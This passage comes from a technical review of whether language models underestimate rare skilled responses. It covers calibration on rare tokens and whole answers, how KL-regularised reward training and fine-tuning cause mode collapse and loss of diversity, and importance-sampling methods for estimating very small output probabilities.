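| Programs | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Going from half a billion to 72 billion parameters roughly halves the error if the exponent is −0.13, and cuts it by more than 80% if the exponent is −0.35. The error therefore shrinks with scale at very different rates for prose and code.

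The match with the toy model is suggestive, but it rests on only three datasets. The theory also concerns the amount of data, while the experiments vary the number of parameters. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports that all the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The larger models still did better on code, which they should not have if counting rare tokens were the whole explanation.

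The errors also appeared mostly when models continued their own text. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from one token to the next, while the entropy of generated text kept rising. A model can therefore give reasonable probabilities for a person's next word and still drift into strange text after writing several hundred words itself. This is a bigger problem for safety schemes that sample long outputs than for those that score one action at a time.

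Developers usually deal with the drift by lowering the sampling temperature or cutting off improbable tokens. Cao and colleagues found that a lower temperature reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. Such methods suppress unusual good choices along with mistakes. The researchers prove that a more selective correction is possible in principle. It lowers a token's probability more when the text after it would be more random, so it can spare a rare word that sensible text would follow. But it would need a separate predictor for every token and every position, which makes it impractical.

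### Rare words

Entropy calibration measures whole distributions, but other researchers have looked directly at how well models predict rare words. A good model should give such words a low probability in most contexts, and *FreqBLiMP* (2026) confirms that base models assign lower probabilities to grammatical sentences that contain rarer words. This is an error only if the probabilities are lower than the words' true frequencies.

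Models keep learning rare words as training goes on. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that they learn low-frequency tokens substantially later than common ones. This supports the view that scale corrects errors on rare text, since an error partway through training may be something the model hasn't learned yet. Larger models seem to improve mostly on common words, though. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the average loss on the 2,500 most frequent words fell from 4.48 nats for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 3.38 nats for one with 6.9 billion. The larger models did not do worse on rare tokens, but common words accounted for most of the improvement.

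*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) studies models trained on graphs written out as text. It compares how often small patterns occur in the training graphs and in a model's output. On one dataset, the rank correlation between the two frequencies was 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones. The models never produced some of the rare patterns. They had learned roughly which patterns were rare, but ranked the rare ones by frequency much less reliably.

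One possible remedy is to let a model look up its training examples. A nearest-neighbour language model stores every context in a large body of text, along with the token that followed it. To predict a new token, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and combines the tokens that followed them with the base model's prediction. Many researchers expected this to help most with rare tokens.

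Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found the opposite. They used the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a store of about 117 million tokens from Wikipedia. On test documents chosen to contain many rare tokens, looking up nearest neighbours in the store reduced perplexity from 17.3 to 15.7. But for tokens that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave them a lower probability on average than GPT-2 did alone. The shortfall was greatest for tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times.

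This usually happened because the search failed to find the right token among its 1,024 neighbours. Rare tokens were scattered thinly among other tokens in the store, and compressing the stored contexts distorted those of rare tokens more. The neighbours then gave the right token a probability of zero. Because they had a weight of 25% in the mixture, the token's final probability was three quarters of GPT-2's own.

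A loss of a quarter is small for coverage, where the concern is factors of 10 or 1,000. The experiment is more useful as a warning about averages, because a change that improved overall log loss worsened predictions for the tokens it was supposed to help. Most of those tokens were also ordinary words in their contexts. Nishida and colleagues give examples such as "intoxicated" and "FreeBSD", which take knowledge but no particular skill to predict.

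### Comparison with what people write

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models with people directly. They used an existing set of 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people had typed the next word for each sentence. They then measured the probability that Pythia models assigned to the first token of each response.

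The best model, with 2.8 billion parameters, underestimated probabilities most in the middle of the range, assigning about 25% to words that three quarters of people chose. Its estimates were about right on average for words that nearly everyone chose and for words that only one person in 100 chose. Larger models ranked people's responses more accurately, but models of every size had this pattern of errors.

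Some of the gap may come from the task. A person asked for one word will probably name a thing, while a sentence on the web might describe it first. The third most likely continuation for a smaller Pythia model was "new", as in "a new hive", but nobody would type "new" as a complete answer. A model could be perfectly calibrated for web text and still give "hive" a lower probability than people do in this experiment.

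The good fit at the rare end is also weaker evidence than it seems. When 100 people respond, a word that only one person gives has an observed frequency of 1%, the lowest possible, but the true probability of such words is lower on average. The Good-Turing method estimates it as 2/100 × N₂/N₁, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of words given by exactly one and exactly two people. If 12 words appear once and 4 appear twice, the estimate is 0.67%. A model that gives the 12 words an average probability of 1% would match their observed frequency but overestimate their true probability by half.

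The average also hides variation. When Jacobs and Grobol repeated the analysis with log-odds, which give more weight to differences between small probabilities, the model underestimated most of the less common responses. This is consistent with the average if a few rare responses receive far too much probability and the rest far too little. However, the experiment can't measure probabilities near 0.0001, and every participant could do the task, which was to finish a simple sentence.

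### What a test of the most likely token misses

Researchers often describe base models as well calibrated, and by the usual measures they are. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 public models on web text from August 2026. For each prediction, they replaced the probability p of the most likely token with a corrected value g(p), using a curve with two adjustable parameters. They multiplied every other token's probability by (1 − g(p))/(1 − p) so that the total stayed at one. If a model were systematically overconfident or underconfident about its top choice, this correction would reduce its log loss on texts not used to fit the curve.

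The correction reduced the loss by only 0.044% at best, and one model got slightly worse. But the correction multiplies the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor, so it can't change them relative to each other. Suppose a model gives 60% to the top token, 0.1% to a clever continuation and 0.001% to a nonsensical one, when the last two figures should be the other way round. The correction would leave their ratio unchanged. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that their test cannot detect such errors.

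They therefore also fitted corrections to the whole distribution. One gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset. The table compares the reductions in log loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Model | Parameters | Top-token correction | Correction to every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.107 | 3.614 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.310 | 0.784 |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.133 | 2.972 |
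| Delphi | 9.7 billion | −0.019 | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.174 | 0.233 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.007 | 0.124 |

For the smallest Pythia model in the table, the fuller correction found more than 30 times as much error. The gains were still under 0.34% of the original loss in every model and were generally smaller in larger models, which favours the optimistic view. Some of the gain may also come from adapting older models to the vocabulary of 2026, since the correction can raise the probability of words that have become more common.

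These gains put a lower limit on the calibration error, because a better correction might have produced larger ones. They are also measured too imprecisely to reveal errors in very small probabilities. If a model gave some class of continuations a total probability of 0.00001 in every context when the true probability was 0.0001, fixing this would save 0.00014 nats per token, or about 0.04 thousandths of a bit per byte. The 95% interval for the largest Qwen2.5 model in the table runs from 0.024 to 0.214, which is too wide to reliably detect an error of that size.

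The corrections also use only the model's probabilities, not the text, so they can't help a model that gives the same prediction in 10,000 contexts and is badly wrong in one of them, as in the earlier example of the strange-looking Go move. To estimate errors of that kind, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared each model's loss with an estimate of the lowest loss possible. The excess was proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.19 and −0.31, depending on the model family, so making a model ten times larger removes between a third and a half of the excess.

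Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared public models that shared a design but started training from different random points. Disagreement between the models accounted for only about 5–15% of the excess loss, and the rest was error they shared. A pessimistic imitator that took the lowest probability from several similar networks would therefore miss most errors of this kind. As models grew, their disagreement also shrank more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict. These figures are averages over ordinary text, however, and the shares depend on the estimate of the lowest possible loss.

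### Calibration of whole answers

A token's probability is hard to interpret when there are many ways to say the same thing, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question from the model and grouped them by meaning. They defined the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. For a calibrated model, the largest group should contain the correct answer for 70% of the questions on which the model's confidence is 70%.

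Base models that answered directly met this standard very well on trivia, factual questions and mathematics problems. Scale made no clear difference. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although they answered far fewer questions correctly.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, it could lower its log loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer in those cases. Training should find such a simple improvement, provided the model can predict its own confidence before it starts writing. They tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models for which the add-on learned this easily were better calibrated.

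This condition fails when the answer depends on a long calculation. Base models lost calibration when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always correct but made up much less than 100% of the samples. On the calculation view, we should expect poor estimates in such cases, but calibration here means agreement with the truth. If the people who wrote the training text also made mistakes, a model that sometimes gets the answer wrong could be imitating them accurately.

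The measure also depends only on the largest group of answers. With 50 samples, the smallest share it could detect is 2%, and the researchers didn't compare the smaller groups with how often people give those answers. Their explanation is weaker for rare answers, because correcting even a tenfold error in their probabilities barely lowers the loss.

### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even a perfectly calibrated model must give probability to false statements about arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. The total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data must roughly match the missing mass, which is the total probability that unseen facts have in real text. Nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods,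 because the training data doesn't show which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false.

In the simplest version of their theorem, the rate of false statements is, with 99% probability, at least

(share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents, F is the number of true facts of this kind and H is the number of similar false statements. If 20% of a million documents each contain a fact found nowhere else, and F/H is tiny, a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time. The theorem assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

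Larger models can't avoid this limit, because it holds for any learning algorithm. More data may not help either. In heavy-tailed data, the share of items that appear only once can stay constant as the sample grows, which is why text generation improved so slowly in the toy model of Cao and colleagues. Developers can reduce falsehoods by giving up some calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) does this by deliberately concentrating probability on facts the model has learned well, but this also makes true statements the model has rarely or never seen less likely.

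None of this applies directly to rare skilled acts. Whether a chess move wins or a proof is valid follows from rules, and Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about such facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also distinguishes arbitrary facts from those that follow from rules. A model that could do the necessary calculation could judge a move it had never seen. The theorem therefore limits how much scale can help with arbitrary facts, but leaves open how much it can help with skilled acts.

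### How little of the evidence concerns skill

Studies of rare words can't settle whether scale corrects models' errors on rare expert text, because skilled text often consists of common words. "Let us count the pairs instead" uses only common words, but in the right place it can be the idea that solves a problem. It is improbable there because few people would think of it. A model could predict every rare word perfectly and still underestimate that sentence's probability by a factor of 1,000.

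Some of the datasets contain skilled work, such as the programming solutions that Cao and colleagues used. Models improved faster with size on these than on prose, but the researchers measured how random the models' programs were, not how much probability the models gave to unusual good solutions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried chess games and computer-checked proofs, where the disagreement between models could be several times higher than on ordinary text but still fell steadily with size. They did not separate the strong moves from the weak ones.

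In Chen and colleagues' graph experiments, a small transformer never learned the choices that required a long calculation, but a larger one might have.

Researchers could run a more realistic version by combining this idea with the artificial language of LeBrun and colleagues. A chess engine could choose its moves at random, with probabilities that depend on a deep search, so researchers would know the true probability of every move, even at 0.0001. Imitators of several sizes could then learn from millions of the engine's games. If larger imitators became accurate on ordinary rare moves but still underestimated those that only the deep search favours, that would be strong evidence for the calculation view.

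## What fine-tuning does to rare but good responses

Most people use language models that have had post-training. Developers fine-tune a base model on chosen examples of good answers, then usually train it further on human preferences or rewards. Even if the base model gives rare expert responses about the right probability, post-training may eliminate those responses.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that training a language model purely to maximise reward leads to "distribution collapse", in which its output shrinks to the few highest-scoring texts. In a post the same year, the pseudonymous researcher Janus described *mode collapse*, now the usual name for the concentration of a model's outputs on a few responses while others lose probability. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later included a plot showing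 that the base model's confidence on exam questions matched its accuracy much better than the post-trained model's did.

### The optimum of reward training

Write b(y) for the base model's probability of response y, π(y) for the trained model's, and R(y) for the reward. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β D(π‖b),

where β is now the strength of the penalty and no longer a distribution, as it was in Cohen and colleagues' argument. To find the best π, define

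π*(y) = b(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term is fixed, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each base probability by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

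Suppose the base model gives two good answers, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The common one gets 0.1 more reward, and β is 0.02. Training multiplies the odds in favour of the common answer by exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148, so the rare answer's probability falls to about 0.00007. The penalty does little to prevent this, because the trained model's KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.01 nats.

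If the rare answer earned 0.1 more instead, its probability would rise to 60%. With equal rewards, the ratio would stay at 99 to 1 for any β.

A rare correct answer can become more common even when the ratio between its probability and that of a common correct answer stays the same. Suppose the base model gives wrong answers 90% of the time, a common correct answer 9.9% of the time and a rare correct answer 0.1% of the time. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, training with a small β raises the common correct answer to 99% and the rare one to 1%, which makes the rare one ten times as likely. If a problem has only one correct answer and the base model gives it 0.01% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.02 raises its probability to almost 100%.

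Losing variety is therefore different from losing skilled responses. At the optimum, a rare skilled response disappears only if other responses earn a higher reward, but human raters may well prefer those other responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that are more probable under the base model, even among equally correct answers. A reward model that predicts these ratings perfectly would still penalise unusual good answers.

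### The claim that such training is designed to collapse

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) argues that the loss of variety comes from the objective itself. By the paper's definition, a model avoids collapse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. Even a model trained to the optimum often fails this test. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times likelier than another that was equally likely before training. When rewards are equal, a correct answer that starts out rare remains less likely than a common one. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same criticism about rare but correct lines of reasoning.

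If the goal is to imitate experts, only the first of these effects is a fault. When experts give one answer 99 times as often as another, a faithful imitator should too.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the base model could give keeps a probability above zero. But that probability could still be as low as 10⁻⁴³, and no one would ever see such a response.

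Some developers swap the two distributions and penalise D(b‖π), which grows quickly when the trained model drops something the base model does. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

π(y) = β b(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the same form as the solution to Jacob and colleagues' chess search. Equal rewards again leave the ratio unchanged, and GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction of the penalty matters less than its strength and the rewards.

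But the direction can matter enormously for rare responses. Λ is never more than β above the highest reward, so a response that earns ΔR less than the best one loses at most a factor of 1 + ΔR/β. Under the usual penalty, it can lose a factor of exp(ΔR/β). In the example with two answers, the rare one falls to 0.0017 instead of 0.00007. With β at 0.001, the largest possible loss is a factor of 101 instead of 10⁴³. In terms of the coverage principle, best-of-N could make up for a factor of 101 with more draws.

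GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer with either "1" or "2", both of which earned the full reward. They used ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one answer. In most runs this was "1", which the base model preferred. The formula can't fully explain this, because the optimal model would have kept the base model's ratio of "1"s to "2"s.

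One reason for the difference is that training programs often don't optimise the stated objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined four ways of adding the KL penalty and found that only one gives the right gradient on average. GRPO, a very popular training algorithm, uses a different one. With another common method, the penalty's gradient averages zero, so on average the penalty has no effect. Even a correct implementation may lose responses before it reaches its optimum.

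### Losses during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way training updates the probabilities. Let aᵢ be the amount by which answer i's reward exceeds the model's current average. If every answer has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, then

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

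Each answer's current probability multiplies its own update, so of two equally good answers, the more common one gains faster.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 30% and 10% and a wrong one with 60%. Under a very weak KL penalty, the optimum would give the correct answers 75% and 25%. But if we follow the equation until the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the correct ones are at 95% and 4%. The rarer correct answer has lost more than half its original probability, even though it always earned full reward.

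Such collapse is avoidable, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. With a KL penalty, the objective's optimum keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. Some algorithms, such as mirror descent, also keep that ratio throughout training. At each step, mirror descent multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of that answer's scaled reward. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) had already suggested that the update rule could cause collapse, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They proposed a rule that moves the model a fixed amount from its starting point for a given reward, but reported mixed results with real networks.

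The same multiplication by current probability can put even the best response at a disadvantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 70%, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.83. The best response's update is 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034, while the second-best's is 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.049, so the second-best's lead grows.

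*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that fine-tuning can make a good response extremely rare, an effect called *coverage collapse*. In the paper's construction, the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, so 26 samples would include it with a probability of at least 99%. During reward training, the average reward rises steadily while the best response's probability becomes exponentially small. Training then stalls because the model almost never produces the response it needs to learn from. This happens even with exact gradients. A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a high final reward is also too weak to protect the best response during training.

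The proposed remedy is to use a strong penalty but periodically replace the base model in that penalty with the latest version of the trained model. If each round comes close enough to its own optimum, the best responses never fall below half their original probability on most prompts. For 100 rounds and a base model that produces the best response one time in six, each round must end within about 0.00000005 nats of its optimum, and the guarantee covers at least 79% of prompts. The full proofs for particular algorithms also assume simplified models with fixed features.

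These resets protect only the responses with the highest reward. Ten rounds with β at 0.2 lead to the same optimum as one round at 0.02. If a rare good answer has a reward 0.1 lower than the common one, its probability still falls from 0.01 to 0.00007.

### How much variety models lose

Like pretraining, supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, so it has no built-in preference for common responses. But it fits the model to new examples, which may be much less varied than human writing. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured the effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had the models write stories that began "Once upon a time", used another model to label features such as the location and genre, and calculated the entropy of the labels.

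Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. Asking post-trained models for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the level of the base models. In Springer and colleagues' own training runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning data better gave less varied responses, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. Larger base models may therefore represent rare responses better, but post-training may also remove those responses more easily.

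In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity through each training stage of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released its intermediate versions. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The preference stage trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

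| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preferences | Rewards | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reward training, kept nearly all its diversity. This is evidence that reinforcement learning does not cause most of the loss in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can preserve more of a model's earlier knowledge than supervised fine-tuning, because it can shift probability towards a rewarded response without disturbing the others. The Think version's large early loss of diversity probably came from training on 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models.

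Some of this lost variety consisted of incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct responses, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, so the model's correct responses had become more alike. On one set of programming problems, only 38% remained. They also sampled at a low temperature of 0.6, which makes every version of the model less likely to produce rare responses.

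#### Agreement with human answers

A model's answers may vary without matching the variation in people's answers. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares models' predictions with the distribution of human answers in 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other questions. A model scores 100 if it matches the human distribution and 0 if it does no better than giving every answer equal probability.

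For 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.94. It disappeared when the entropy of the human answers reached about 80% of its maximum, which for two options means a split of roughly 76–24. Beyond that point, tuning lowered scores. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by making their answers less spread out.

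A model can score well on questions with broad agreement even after fine-tuning has removed the minority answer from its predictions. Suppose 95% of people choose one option and 5% choose the other. A base model that predicts 70–30 scores 44 on the benchmark's basic formula, while a tuned model that predicts 100–0 scores 89.

The comparison also mixes the effect of tuning with a change in how the probabilities were measured. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because this gave better results for the tuned models. The distributions that tuned models sample from may therefore be further from human behaviour than these scores suggest.

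The percentages that models state for unlikely choices can also vary between repetitions. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports as a destination, and ran similar tests with restaurants and products. The probabilities of the most likely choices stabilised after a few repetitions, and most of the remaining variation was in the tail. In one set of 20 repetitions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave some probability to 19 airports in its first answer and to 32 across all 20 answers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the number rose from 29 to 100.

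The stated percentages also varied more between Llama models of different sizes than between prompts given to the same model. At most one of the models could match real travellers, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether any did. Their results are evidence against using stated percentages to estimate rare choices, but they don't show how much of the variation comes from post-training, because the study did not compare tuned models with base models.

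#### Calibration before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the comparison for calibration in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
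| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning increased the gap by 13.1 points on average, and by 15.8 points when the researchers also used the chat format. It raised accuracy by only 3.7 points.

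The formula for the optimum suggests one reason. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions on which option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. Training with log loss teaches it to give A a probability of 70% and B 30%. If a correct answer instead gets a reward of 1, A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's, and at β = 0.02 the optimum gives B a probability of about one in a billion. The model then almost always answers A, so it is right more often, but it gives A a probability of nearly 100% when A is right only 70% of the time.

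This result doesn't directly concern rare responses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probabilities of all four options, not just the most likely one, but sorted them into bands ten percentage points wide, so an option at 9% and one at 0.01% fall into the same band.

### When skilled responses disappear

The same reasoning applies to the strange-looking Go move that wins in only one position out of 10,000. An imitator that can't recognise that position still gives the move a probability of 0.0001, so a long search through its samples could find it. If good moves earn 1, bad moves earn 0, and an ordinary move is good 90% of the time, reward training at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds against the strange move by about e⁴⁵. The trained model plays better on average, but it almost never samples the winning move. If it could recognise the position, the same training would make the move almost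 certain there.

Repeated sampling shows signs of both effects. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), earlier work on six training algorithms found that reward-trained models solve more problems than their base models with a few samples, but fewer with tens or hundreds. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, and reward training makes the correct answer certain on 60 of them but eliminates it on the other 40. With one sample per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the base model solves about 2%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 46 samples and solves about 92% at 128.

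Reward-trained models do not always fall behind, as the programming results in *AceReason-Nemotron* showed earlier. Even when they keep up, they may have lost all but the most obvious way of solving each problem.

Chess allows a more direct measurement. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a strong network that had learned to imitate an engine's search and trained it further on games against itself, without search. They then measured how likely it was to play the whole winning line in positions with a forced checkmate.

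Without any penalty, this training made short checkmates more likely and long ones rarer. For mates in five moves, the geometric mean probability of the winning line fell to 7% of its original value. A drop of about 40% in the probability of each of the winner's five moves would be enough to cause this. The usual bonus for random variety lowered the winning line's probability at every length. The only method that raised it at every length was a penalty on D(b‖π), which protects moves to which the original network gave substantial probability. The more usual penalty, D(π‖b), gave about the same playing strength but lost the hardest solutions, as the two formulas suggest.

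Training with the D(b‖π) penalty raised accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%, and most of the newly solved puzzles were ones the original network had nearly solved. It recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. At the theoretical optimum, a winning move that starts with a probability of 0.0001 can become almost certain, but the network has to play the move before it can be rewarded for it. A move that rare has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000 attempts at the same position.

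This is the best available evidence on rare skilled actions, although the network had imitated an engine, not people, and the further training lasted only about 2,000 steps. The experiment also showed that narrow rewards can reduce overall skill. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in playing strength.

### Remedies

Changing the rewards can restore variety. GX-Chen and colleagues give rarer good responses a bonus just large enough to cancel their lower base probability. In the example with two good answers, they would count both as equally good and give the rare one an extra β ln 99, or 0.092, which makes each answer 50% likely. In the "1 or 2" experiment, many runs with this bonus produced the two answers about equally often. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the estimated probability of the outcome, so that each outcome's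 probability becomes proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good targets, the standard method settled on one target, while theirs found all four.

Neither method makes a model a more accurate imitator. If experts give the rare answer 1% of the time, a model that gives it 50% of the time overestimates its probability fifty-fold. Both methods also work on responses that the model produces during training, so they can't reinforce a response that the model never produces.

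*MaD-RL* (2026) describes rewards that train a model to match a chosen distribution, which could in principle be the human one. But the method requires knowing that distribution in advance. It also estimates the model's own frequencies by counting its outputs, which takes far too many samples for very rare responses.

Springer and colleagues try to keep the base model's variety by separating what a response is about from how it is written. During pretraining, each document follows a short description of its topic, type of text and other features. During fine-tuning, the model sees these descriptions but isn't trained to predict them, so it should keep its tendency to choose varied ones. When it answers a question, it first writes a description and then a response that fits it. In the best case, models trained this way lost only a sixth as much variety as ordinary fine-tuned models. On stories,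 a version with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap with the base model.

This method could help with skilled responses that depend on an unusual plan, such as a proof that begins by counting pairs. It would help less if the skill lies in carrying out the plan, because fine-tuning can still change how the model does that. The method also has to start in pretraining, so developers can't apply it to an existing base model.

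Skobelev and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that fine-tuning need not cause collapse. They trained models on samples of what people do, then measured how alike the responses were. Their measure was the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical or, for programs, the average similarity between the two. They divided the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model's responses are less varied than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied.

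On three large social surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough human responses, all four models had ratios close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides. Post-training can therefore correct errors in either direction if its data reflect the people the model should imitate. In the SimBench tests, Centaur, a family of Llama models fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments, similarly improved on its base model by preserving the spread of human answers, but it scored only 8.54 overall, while the ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 16.56.

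Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two matching probabilities differ by at most the square root of D(p‖q), where p is the human distribution and q the model's. Low log loss therefore guarantees roughly the right variety, but the reverse is not true. The probability that two responses match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all responses, so a response with a probability of 0.0001 adds only 0.00000001. A model could lose every response that rare and still have a ratio very close to 1.

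Developers who need the probabilities of rare human responses can also keep the base model and use the tuned model only to judge the base model's outputs. This avoids the losses from post-training but leaves any errors the base model already had.

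## Whether very small probabilities can be measured at all

To find an imitator's errors on rare acts, researchers need to know how likely the model is to perform them and how likely people are to. These two probabilities are easy to confuse. For example, AlphaGo's figure of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 is the model's probability, so it can't establish how often people would play the move.

A chess or Go network gives a probability for every legal move, so the model's probability of a rare move can be read directly from its output. Language models are harder to measure because the same idea for a proof can be worded in countless ways, each with a tiny probability that counts towards the total. We may also want to know how often a model does something across many different prompts. Several groups have developed ways to estimate such totals, mostly to detect dangerous behaviour, but their methods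 estimate only the model's probabilities, and not those of the experts it imitates.

### Finding outputs that random sampling would miss

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem. They fed random strings to small transformers with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The strings came from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. To measure reference frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings (2³²) from each distribution, then picked up to 256 target tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,536 runs (2¹⁶), so ordinary sampling would usually not produce a given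 target even once.

Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing strings from a different distribution, in which the target is much more common, and correcting for the change. If string x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, each sampled string that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a model outputs the target after one string in ten million, and the new distribution makes each of those strings 100,000 times as likely. About 1% of samples then produce the target, and each counts as 0.00001, so the average over all samples is about 0.0000001, which matches the original one in ten million.

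A good q is hard to find. One of Wu and Hilton's methods, which I will call token-wise sampling, uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the model's score for the target, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. Their random-walk method can find such combinations because it changes one token at a time and favours whole strings that give the target a high score.

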